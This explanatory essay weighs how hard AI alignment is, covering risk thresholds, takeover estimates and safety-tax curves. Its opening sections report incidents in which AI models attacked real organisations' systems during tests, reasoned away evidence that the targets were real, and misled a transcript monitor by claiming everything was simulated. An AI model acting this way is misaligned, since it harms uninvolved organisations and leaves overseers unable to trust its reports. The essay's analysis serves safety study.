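In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the released versions' safeguards against hacking. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs involving four models.

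How often models do this depends on which runs one counts. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), the July disclosure covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were part of an incident, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. But fewer than one in fifty of those transcripts showed even a possible sign of internet access, so in most of them the model had no opportunity to break into anything real.

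The UK government's AI Security Institute got much worse results in its own security tests of one of these models, Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards were again off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

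None of these figures is a general failure rate for Claude. Estimating the risk in a given setting requires the number of runs in that setting, such as runs in which a model had a real connection, no safeguards and no permitted way to finish its task. Anthropic's totals don't count such runs separately. The seven runs are also not all independent evidence, because four of them were repeats of one test in which the same model attacked the same target.

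Even without a proper count, the cases show that these models can do such a thing, and how it can happen. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mentioned the possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

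Anthropic simulated several such situations to measure how often this happens, and the rate for Mythos 5 varied widely with the setting. The model was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs of a security exercise that it couldn't complete within the rules. In coding tasks, it tried to get past the limits of its test environment in about 60% of runs. In a simplified version of an attack that another company's AI had carried out, it never attacked. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, because a model that recognises a simulation may be right to worry less about harm.

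Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied most closely. The filters that block hacking in its released models would have stopped all three, and the filter in its coding product would have stopped two. However, an AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. The monitor did worse when it could read the model's reasoning, flagging about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% when it couldn't.

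### The care of the people in charge

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames the incidents in Anthropic's own tests on both poor operational security and the models' alignment. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Even without that isolation, a better-aligned model would have stopped when it found itself on the real internet.

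Smaller lapses also mattered. In all four incidents, the instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A sentence or two from a careful operator might have made a large difference, though it would be unwise to rely on this with a model like Mythos 5.

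Developers can be careless or mistaken long before anyone uses a model. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and stopping, and another version without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. In a later experiment, more training on such exercises reduced the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

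This is a small example of the worry in the steam-engine essay. Evan Hubinger wrote that if developers only need to train away faults that are easy to detect, the problem is at the easy end of Olah's chart, and he doesn't expect them to fail there. The essay says they probably will, unless companies and governments start taking the risk of extinction more seriously. A sufficiently careful company could help by building superintelligence first, but according to the essay, no leading company has credibly shown that it would do the right thing.

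The Mythos 5 case gives the essay's argument some support, since the developer had a promising remedy and left it out to make the product more pleasant to use. But Anthropic could investigate the mistake, publish it and train its next models differently, whereas the essay's argument depends on a last mistake that nobody survives to correct. Martin's scale connects the two worries. At its easiest levels, where ordinary human feedback is enough, recklessness and poor oversight account for more of the danger, because the techniques work only if people apply them carefully.

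Buck Shlegeris has moved towards this view. Five years earlier he thought that fixing misalignment would take a brilliant insight. He now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them especially hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies will bother with. He could reasonably say that alignment has turned out easier than he expected for a careful developer, but not for the developers that exist.

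Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how much the risk from AI depends on the effort put into safety. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his estimate that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies race and make only a small effort on safety. He has since raised the lower figure to about 19%, so he now expects even a strong international agreement to achieve less than he once did. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that the amount of effort could change the risk by more than a factor of two. Quoting the 7% alone as Greenblatt's forecast would be misleading, because it assumed international coordination and heavy investment.

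Eli Lifland, who worked with Greenblatt on *AI 2040*, a scenario for slowing down AI development, expects an even larger absolute difference. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives his estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI: 25% in a near-maximum-speed race, 40% if the leading company spends some of its lead on safety, and 72% under a verified international slowdown. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. The slowdown would also leave about six years, instead of one, between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over, so the benefit doesn't come only from people being more conscientious.

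Suppose two people accept Lifland's figures for the race and the slowdown, and for simplicity ignore every other possibility. One thinks a race is 90% likely, so they should put the risk of takeover at about 70%. The other thinks a slowdown is 90% likely, so they should put it at about 33%. They agree about how AI systems will behave in each case and disagree only about politics, but anyone who asked them only how dangerous misaligned AI is would probably conclude that they disagreed about the technology.

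## How much remaining risk counts as aligned enough?

Someone who knew the exact chance of an AI takeover would still have to decide whether it was low enough. People who write about AI have set the highest acceptable risk anywhere from one in two to one in 100 million. A 1% chance of disaster is one-fiftieth of the highest of these limits and a million times the lowest.

### From one in two to one in 100 million

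Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set the most lenient well-known threshold in a 2022 essay that MIRI has since republished. He would accept a powerful AI that performs a superhuman engineering task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He calls anything safer "a nice luxury". He counts alignment as solved if anyone survives, and doesn't ask for perfect values or a proof of safety.

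Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defines "safe" by this threshold, but adds that the AI must be able to end the period in which somebody else could build a deadly one. He doesn't think safety means never taking a risk, and points out that ordinary engineers don't treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else.

Accepting a 50% risk to a billion lives makes sense only because both men expect something worse otherwise. Yudkowsky thinks that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If waiting means almost certain death, a 50% risk is an improvement, but someone who thinks that people could safely wait has no reason to accept it.

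Such a lax threshold also makes Yudkowsky's pessimism more extreme than it may sound. When he calls alignment too difficult, he means that people aren't on course to reduce the risk even to 50%. By contrast, a safety regulator who says that nobody has aligned AI well enough may mean only that the risk is above one in a million.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are far more optimistic, putting the risk at about 1% in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They call it "a tail risk worth considering", though not the world's dominant source of risk, as quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with them. Their 1% is an estimate of the risk, not a threshold for how much is acceptable, and a risk worth considering may still be unacceptable. A low-probability risk can also be large compared with other dangers. Transformer notes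 that even 5%, the bottom of David Dalrymple's revised estimate for extinction, is higher than some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined.

Byrnes also uses the 1% figure for two different risks. Byrnes first describes it as the chance of human extinction, but later argues that nobody who thinks carefully could give so low a chance of there ever being a catastrophic AI takeover, which might leave people alive. Byrnes's main objection is that an easy technical solution wouldn't make the risk low, because some people wouldn't use it. One commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* couldn't tell whether Pope and Belrose meant AI much smarter than the smartest humans or language models only a little smarter, although another comment quotes them as saying that even superhuman AI will remain more controllable than people are.

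Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sets by far the strictest standard. He said in December 2025 that companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risk that people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, he asks for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He says that their chief executives admit to a risk of one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

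Belrose and Pope could therefore call AI easy to control, and Russell could call it wildly unsafe, even if all three gave the same 1% estimate. Russell probably expects worse than they do, but readers can't tell that from the words "easy" and "unsafe".

### Is nearly all the difficulty in getting below certain death?

Yudkowsky doesn't care much about the exact threshold because he thinks practically all the difficulty lies in getting below near-certain death for everyone. He thinks a developer who managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. Soares compares it to finding a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Someone could then run the circuit repeatedly and take the majority answer, which would be right 95% of the time after about 6,800 runs.

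Majority voting works because the circuit's errors are independent and not fatal. Copies of an AI tend to share faults, and a fatal error may leave no chance to run the system again. The comparison works better as a point about understanding. Yudkowsky thinks that if people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If alignment is like that, developers will either have the crucial ideas or lack them, so few will end up with an intermediate risk such as 30%.

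The claim depends on whether developers can remove faults completely or only reduce the danger from each, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a new AI has ten separate faults, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone, so that people have about one chance in 1,000 of surviving. If developers can remove the faults completely, one at a time, the risk is still 50% after nine repairs and falls to zero after the tenth. Suppose instead that no fault can be removed completely, and each round of work on all ten halves each fault's chance of killing everyone. The table compares the two cases.

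| Risk threshold | Repairs needed if faults can be removed | Rounds needed if faults can only be made rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 5% | 10 | 7 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 |
| One in a million | 10 | 23 |
| One in 100 million | 10 | 29 |

Yudkowsky's claim is true in the middle column but false in the right-hand column, because there getting from 50% to 5% takes more rounds than getting to 50% did. For the claim to hold in reality, the right ideas have to eliminate faults rather than make them rarer. Engineering has examples of both. A programming language that checks every memory access eliminates a whole class of bugs, while spam filters have improved for decades and still let some spam through. The claim also requires that there be no other large source of risk, such as a careless competitor, that the ideas can't reduce.

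Ryan Greenblatt's estimates suggest the gradual kind. Transformer quotes him saying that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". Even for a world that invests heavily in safety and coordinates internationally, he put the risk at 7%, which is above 5%. His estimates are an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's claim, because he doesn't start from near-certain disaster and much of the effort he has in mind is political.

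If Yudkowsky is right, reducing the risk to 5% is not much harder than reducing it to 50%. But he doesn't claim the same about reducing it from 5% to one in 100 million, so a developer who met his standard could still have nearly all the work of meeting Russell's left to do.

### Comparison with other industries

Russell bases his threshold on nuclear power. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell compares a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a meltdown with a one-in-100-million chance of extinction. Making the threshold a hundred times stricter for extinction is a modest adjustment, because even the worst reactor accident leaves nearly everyone in the world alive.

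But reactor safety offers more than one possible number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core, and in 1986 it proposed one in a million a year for a large release of radioactive material. Both figures are per reactor. The world has more than 400 reactors, so if each only just met the one-in-a-million standard, the yearly chance of a large release somewhere would be more than one in 2,500. Similarly, every model that AI companies run could meet a risk threshold while the industry's total risk exceeded it.

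Russell has also compared AI with asteroid strikes. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives roughly once in 100 million years, which matches his threshold. But nobody chose the asteroid risk or benefits from it. People might reasonably tolerate more risk from a technology that cures diseases, or less from one that a company is building on purpose.

### Weighing the benefits

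In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it whenever they like. Jones values a year of life at about six times an average American's annual consumption. He measures wellbeing by the logarithm of consumption, so doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing.

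On this scale, death is 0, wellbeing starts at 6, and each year of AI adds 0.1. Each year also carries a 1% chance of losing everything. At first that is an expected loss of 0.06, which is less than the gain, so people should go ahead. The expected loss grows as they get richer, because they have more to lose. After 40 years, wellbeing reaches 10 and the expected loss from another year equals the 0.1 gain, so they should stop. Consumption is then about 55 times its original level, and the chance that everyone has died before then is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33%.

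The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year brings a loss of 0.12 and a gain of only 0.1, so people should never start. They should also stop much sooner if extra consumption matters less to the rich than logarithmic utility implies. If relative risk aversion is 2 rather than 1, a common alternative, people stop after four or five years and run a total risk of about 4%. Jones finds that they should accept considerably more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, since they could then gain years of life as well as lose them.

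This simple model leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. If a few years of research would greatly reduce the yearly risk, waiting would postpone the benefits rather than forfeit them, and a gamble that looked worthwhile might become foolish. The yearly risk accepted in Jones's starting example is a million times Russell's threshold. Much of that gap comes from counting the benefits, which a comparison with reactors doesn't do directly.

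### Rules set by institutions

Companies and regulators could also write a risk threshold into their rules, an approach Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A rule might, for example, limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of damage. Many companies instead use *capability thresholds*, which specify the capabilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

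Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. They consider government regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

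Companies have mostly published capability thresholds without the risk thresholds that are supposed to justify them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, defines the harm it covers fairly precisely, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists capabilities that require safeguards sufficient to reduce the risk, but it gives no probability, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1% risk or only a 0.001% one. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice, companies should state when they would accept a risk, but they can still define the levels by capability.

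Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the grades that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, gave nine companies in July 2026. The industry's worst marks were for existential safety. The institute credited companies with research on interpretability, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and plans for a loss of control, but judged these inadequate to keep a sufficiently capable system from escaping. Several of the graders, including Russell, have strong concerns about advanced AI. A reader who tolerates more risk could accept all of the institute's findings about the companies and still give them better grades.

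Russell has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

### What national security specialists would accept

Officials may struggle to agree on those levels, judging by a survey from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 specialists, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The survey asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the wealth and strategic advantage that leadership in AI would bring. About 35% said less than 1%. Another 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. About a quarter were too uncertain to name a threshold.

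The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe before 2050 that kills more than ten million people. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's two answers and found that 61% put the risk at or above their own threshold. However, only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, less than a third of those surveyed. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives the percentage but not the number of people it is based on.

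Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers. Someone who expected a 2% risk and would tolerate 4% could have picked "1% to under 5%" twice and been counted as having reached their threshold. The other 25, or 45% of the 56, clearly thought the risk was too high.

The institute found its respondents through professional networks and referrals from respondents, so people who already worried about AI may be over-represented. The catastrophe could also come from terrorists using a perfectly obedient AI, and 72% of respondents put that kind of misuse among their top three threats. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how well aligned these people think AI is, and better evidence of how much thresholds differ among people with similar careers.

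They agreed much more about particular actions, with 96% saying that humans rather than AI should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to rule out, whatever the odds, may be more urgent than deciding how much risk to accept.

### Risks in different units

People can compare an estimate with a threshold only if both cover the same period. If the risk is *r* each year, the chance of at least one disaster in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*, the same formula as for many decisions. A 1% yearly risk, which sounds tolerable to some people, comes to about 63% over a century.

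| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| One in a million | One in 100,000 | One in 10,000 |
| One in 100 million | One in 10 million | One in a million |

Belrose and Pope's 1% is a million times Russell's threshold if it is a yearly risk. If it covers a century, it is about one in 10,000 a year, or 10,000 times the threshold. The period matters for the chief executives' figures too. A one-in-five risk is 20 million times Russell's threshold if it applies to a single year, but about a million times if it is spread over twenty years. These multiples also depend on the threshold chosen. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), an interview, Russell estimates that AI must become between 100,000 and a million times safer, which is roughly the result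 of comparing the executives' figures with a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown.

These conversions assume that the risk is the same every year, which few people who worry about superintelligence believe. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, 10% is about 1% a year, which would add up to 65% over a century. But if most of the danger comes while people are first building superintelligence, the yearly risk could be tiny now, very high for a short time, and low again afterwards if people survive. The chance of surviving the whole transition is a clearer way to describe a risk like that.

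The survey asked for the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and the median answer was 33%. In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology mistakes this probability for a share of people, saying that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. The survey found that 87% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, but the median doesn't show how many thought it more likely than not.

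### Being safe and being shown to be safe

Russell wants developers to prove that the risk is low enough, which is harder than making it low enough. A model that errs once in a billion decisions and one that errs once in 10,000 will probably both make a thousand test decisions without a mistake. The first might already be safe enough for its job, but its developer couldn't tell from this test.

Statisticians have a simple rule that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

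A thousand clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Five would be enough for Yudkowsky's 50% threshold, but showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails. A strict threshold can therefore make alignment much harder to demonstrate, even if it doesn't make the model harder to train.

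However, the trials have to match real use. Three million customer-service chats provide little evidence of how a model will behave when it runs a power grid. Even five representative trials of whether an AI would attempt a takeover would be too dangerous to run, because each would have to give the AI a real opportunity to seize power.

Nuclear engineers can't rely on clean records either. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Several have melted down, but even a perfect record would show only that the yearly rate was below about one in 6,700 per reactor. Engineers get figures like one in a million by estimating how often each pump, valve and backup generator fails and calculating which combinations of failures would cause an accident. They can do this because they know what the parts are for and have seen many of them break. AI developers don't yet understand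 the inside of a large model well enough to make a similar calculation.

Soares doesn't expect anyone to prove much about such systems, and neither he nor Yudkowsky asks for proof. But Yudkowsky does want "justifiable cause to believe" that a powerful AI won't kill everyone, so even his threshold requires some evidence. If good behaviour in harmless tests can't provide that evidence, it has to come from understanding how the system works and why its training should produce the right behaviour. Someone might think that present methods will probably turn out fine but that nobody will be able to show it in advance. That person could call alignment easy if "aligned enough" means safe, or nearly impossible if it means shown to be safe.

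## How do the three choices combine?

Aligning a system usually takes more work when the system is more capable, when its users give it more freedom and when the limit on risk is stricter. These effects compound, so two people with different systems in mind may be thinking of tasks that differ in size by a factor of hundreds. It therefore makes more sense to treat difficulty as an amount of work that depends on capability, deployment setting and risk threshold than as a single number.

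*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* offers a guess at the total work needed to align superintelligence, which is one point on the function. It converts Olah's chart into person-years, using rough estimates from AI models. Steam-engine safety took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between 1700 and 1900, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 so far, and the author guesses that 10–20% of the job is done. If the middle figure of 10,000 is right and progress continues at the same rate per person-year, the whole job will take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. A hospital that wants to know how much work it would take to make a present-day assistant safe needs an estimate for a different point.

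### The safety tax as a curve

In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats two views of spending on alignment as special cases of one curve. Some people hope to find a solution to alignment, after which the spending can stop. Others talk about a safety tax, as if developers will always have to spend a fixed share on safety.

The curve shows the level of safety *S* that a dangerous technology needs at each capability level *C*. If the problem is "once-and-done", *S* rises until somebody finds the solution and then stays flat. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also work in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. If the problem is "ongoing", *S* keeps rising, as in computer security, where new technology keeps creating new ways to attack. Most problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message, solved the problem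 of noisy signals, but using them always makes transmission slightly less efficient. In computer security, engineers often find a permanent fix for a particular hole.

Cotton-Barratt measures both *S* and *C* by the work needed to reach them, in dollars or researcher-months, so the safety tax is *S* divided by *C*. If a once-and-done problem costs $500 million to solve, the tax is 50% when developers have spent $1 billion on capability, 5% at $10 billion and 0.5% at $100 billion. If an ongoing problem requires another $500 million of safety work for every $1 billion spent on capability, the tax stays at 50%.

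Cotton-Barratt uses logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the amount by ten, because spending on a technology can grow a thousandfold. A constant tax *t* means that *S* = *tC*, so log *S* = log *C* + log *t*. This is a straight line at 45 degrees, and a higher tax gives a parallel line further up. If a technology's curve stays below the 10% line, developers can keep it safe by always spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability. He also plots the tax against capability, which makes any peak easy to see.

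He expects the tax to peak for most dangerous technologies. It starts low because a powerless technology needs little safety work. As the technology develops, developers have to pay for research into how to make it safe, as well as the running costs of safety. Once the technology is mature, nothing important is left to discover, so they pay only the running costs and the tax settles at a long-run level. There could be several peaks, or none above the long-run level if the safety research finishes early enough.

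Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak height of the safety tax matters most for whether people will invest enough in safety. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to manage, but if safety ever needs 1,000 times as much investment as capability, people will need "some very serious coordination". How suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the tax is in the long run also matter. Just after a big jump in capability, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while.

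### A contour for each level of risk

A single curve dividing safe from unsafe doesn't show how much risk counts as safe, so Cotton-Barratt replaces it with contours, like the lines of equal height on a map. Each contour shows the tax needed to keep the risk at one level as capability grows. A government that will accept a 1% risk can follow the 1% contour to find the tax required. If it knows instead how large a tax companies will accept, it can read off the risk.

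One can also start from the safety research done so far and work out how capable a system people can handle. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this capability level the "safety range" and treats a developer as safe only while its systems stay below it. Racing makes it harder to stay below that level, because if new models arrive twice as fast, each is in use for half as long before it is replaced, and researchers get less safety work out of it.

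Where the contours are close together, a small increase in spending greatly reduces the risk. Cotton-Barratt expects this when people understand a problem well and can become safer by adding backups. Where the contours are far apart, each reduction in risk is expensive. He suggests AI may be like this because people have little idea how hard the problem is.

Not knowing how much work is enough can spread the contours out even if a complete solution exists. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that 1,000 researcher-years would be enough to find it, a 90% chance that 10,000 would be enough, and a 99% chance that 100,000 would. (These numbers are invented.) If developers will go ahead after a fixed amount of work, and failure is fatal, the risks at those three levels are 50%, 10% and 1%. Each reduction in risk takes ten times as much work. But if researchers could recognise the solution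 when they found it, they could stop there, and the contours would move closer together. Otherwise they would have to keep doing work that might be unnecessary.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting below near-certain death. On a chart like this, their 50% and 5% contours would almost touch, far above the level of effort developers are on course to make. In the essay that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky compares the missing ideas to an improvement in neural networks. For decades most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that carry the training signal badly through many layers. ReLU, a simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero, replaced them and works much better. A safety idea like that would be hard to find but easy to use, and could take developers across several contours at once.

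Soares limits this claim to very powerful AI. Alignment difficulty is low for weaker systems, since developers can already build AI that won't destroy the world.

Someone could accept the comparison with ReLU and still draw the contours far apart. Yudkowsky is confident that the missing ideas can't be found in the time available. But someone who thinks finding them could take anywhere from five to fifty years should expect each extra year of work to reduce the risk a little, even if finding them would remove almost all of it.

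### Where the peak might be

In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt argues that existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, probably peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks systems about as smart as people would struggle to cause such a disaster. They would find it hard to build their own power base, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, because it needs so much computing power. They might try to steer an existing laboratory from within, but its staff could watch for this and would have far more physical power.

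He expects the tax to have fallen again by the time systems are strongly superintelligent. Moderately superintelligent AI would already have helped work out much of the theory of supervising smarter systems. Developers might also know how to build minds that think safely without much oversight. A new type of AI could make some of these methods obsolete, but he thinks more general lessons would carry over.

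Between these stages, AI may become very good at capability research before it is any good at safety research. Tests of whether a model has become more capable are easier to design than tests of whether it has become safer. Safety research may also need some philosophical judgement to recognise which directions are safe. One reader doubted that a superintelligence would have such judgement unless developers worked hard to provide it, and put the chance at only 30–40% even for one that tried to do what people wanted.

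*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) supports the idea that AI will find safety research harder. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging the results. AI researchers could therefore produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. This helps explain why the tax might rise, but it also casts doubt on the later fall, because strongly superintelligent systems might inherit mistakes that nobody noticed.

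Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident about where the peak is. His forecast seems to conflict with Shlegeris's expectation that alignment gets harder well above human level, but they may be describing different quantities. For example, if capability work grows tenfold, the tax (safety work relative to capability work) falls by four-fifths even though safety work doubles.

### A slope and a cost ratio

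Stephen McAleese describes a simpler relationship in the discussion under *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*. Difficulty plotted against capability is a straight line, and people disagree about how steep it is. In a very optimistic world the line is almost flat, and the most capable AI is no harder to align than today's. In a pessimistic world the line is steep, because deception and self-preservation become much more likely as AI improves. Safety research could then keep up only if somebody limited capability progress.

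McAleese was responding to Sammy Martin, who had called the chart a useful addition to the ten levels. Martin had suggested that most people are thinking of the problem that needs solving, and that they disagree partly about how capable an AI it requires. Two people could agree about the slope, but one might think a slightly better model than today's could make the world safe, while the other thinks it would take superintelligence. They would read their answers from different points on the same line. A straight line has no peak, so it can match only part of Cotton-Barratt's curve.

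*AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute, defines difficulty by cost. Safety is easy if reliably preventing catastrophe costs developers 1–10% of what they spend developing the system, medium if it costs 10–100%, and hard or near impossible if it costs more. Dafoe compares the hard case to landing on the Moon without a test launch, and also allows for the answer "we don't know".

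On Cotton-Barratt's chart these categories are roughly horizontal bands, and a single curve can pass through all of them. Someone who expects safety to add 5% to the cost of a refund assistant and 500% to the cost of superintelligence could honestly answer either "easy" or "hard". Dafoe's wording makes this more likely, because the medium category refers to "powerful systems" and the hard one to superintelligence.

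Dafoe also considers whether anyone will pay for safety. In the medium category, companies may already have good reasons to do so, or may acquire them after a few accidents. People may manage despite imperfect incentives, as they have with nuclear weapons, or they may fail because of the pursuit of profit and overconfidence. Time can matter as much as money, since a problem that would be manageable with two years to work on the finished system could be almost impossible without them.

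*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a mathematical model of how safety research reduces risk, measured by how many times the research halves the monthly chance of catastrophe. In the main scenario, the final model without protection would be 57 times as dangerous as a limit of roughly 1% a month allows, so researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times. Even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, which adds up to about 17 months. By the same arithmetic, meeting a limit ten times stricter would take about ten more months.

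Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts with a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, a tax of 10%. If the laboratory shifts computing power from serving customers to safety, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The same policy can therefore put a laboratory on very different contours, depending on how dangerous AI was initially. These figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements.

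### An invented example

A made-up formula shows how much the three choices can matter together:

effort in researcher-years = 1,000 × capability factor × setting factor × log₁₀(1/risk)

The capability factor is 1 for an AI about as good as a skilled person at programming and 10 for one far better than any person. The setting factor is 1 for limited use and 5 for wide autonomy. Risk is the highest acceptable chance of a serious accident within a year. The logarithm is the number of times 100% must be divided by ten to reach that chance, so it is 1 for a 10% risk and 4 for a 0.01% risk.

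Anna and Ben both believe this formula. When someone asks them how hard alignment is, Anna pictures a human-level programmer in limited use and accepts a 10% risk, so she answers 1,000 researcher-years. Ben pictures a superhuman programmer with wide autonomy and accepts only a 0.01% risk, so he answers 200,000. The table starts with Anna's case and changes one choice at a time.

| Case | Calculation | Researcher-years |
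|---|---|---|
| Anna's case | 1,000 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1,000 |
| Superhuman capability only | 1,000 × 10 × 1 × 1 | 10,000 |
| Wide autonomy only | 1,000 × 1 × 5 × 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% risk only | 1,000 × 1 × 1 × 4 | 4,000 |
| Ben's case | 1,000 × 10 × 5 × 4 | 200,000 |

Each change alone multiplies the effort by at most ten, but together they multiply it by 200. Made separately, the changes would add a total of only 16,000 researcher-years, so most of the gap between Anna and Ben comes from combining them. This also means that the effect of raising capability depends on the other two choices. It adds 9,000 researcher-years with Anna's setting and threshold, but 180,000 with Ben's.

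Matching answers can be misleading too. Suppose Carla thinks every alignment task is 200 times harder than Anna and Ben think it is. If she pictures Anna's case, she will answer 200,000, the same as Ben. A survey would show Ben and Carla agreeing and Anna as the outlier, although Carla is the only one with different beliefs.

Yudkowsky would reject the formula itself, because it implies that reducing the risk from 50% to 5% takes more than three times as much effort as reducing it to 50% in the first place.

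### What the formula leaves out

Capability and safety each have several parts that can vary separately. A model can prove a famous theorem and still fail at office work, and developers can make it more honest without making it harder for outsiders to manipulate. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this is true of his own curves, and adds that earlier investments may stop mattering if a different kind of AI replaces the current one.

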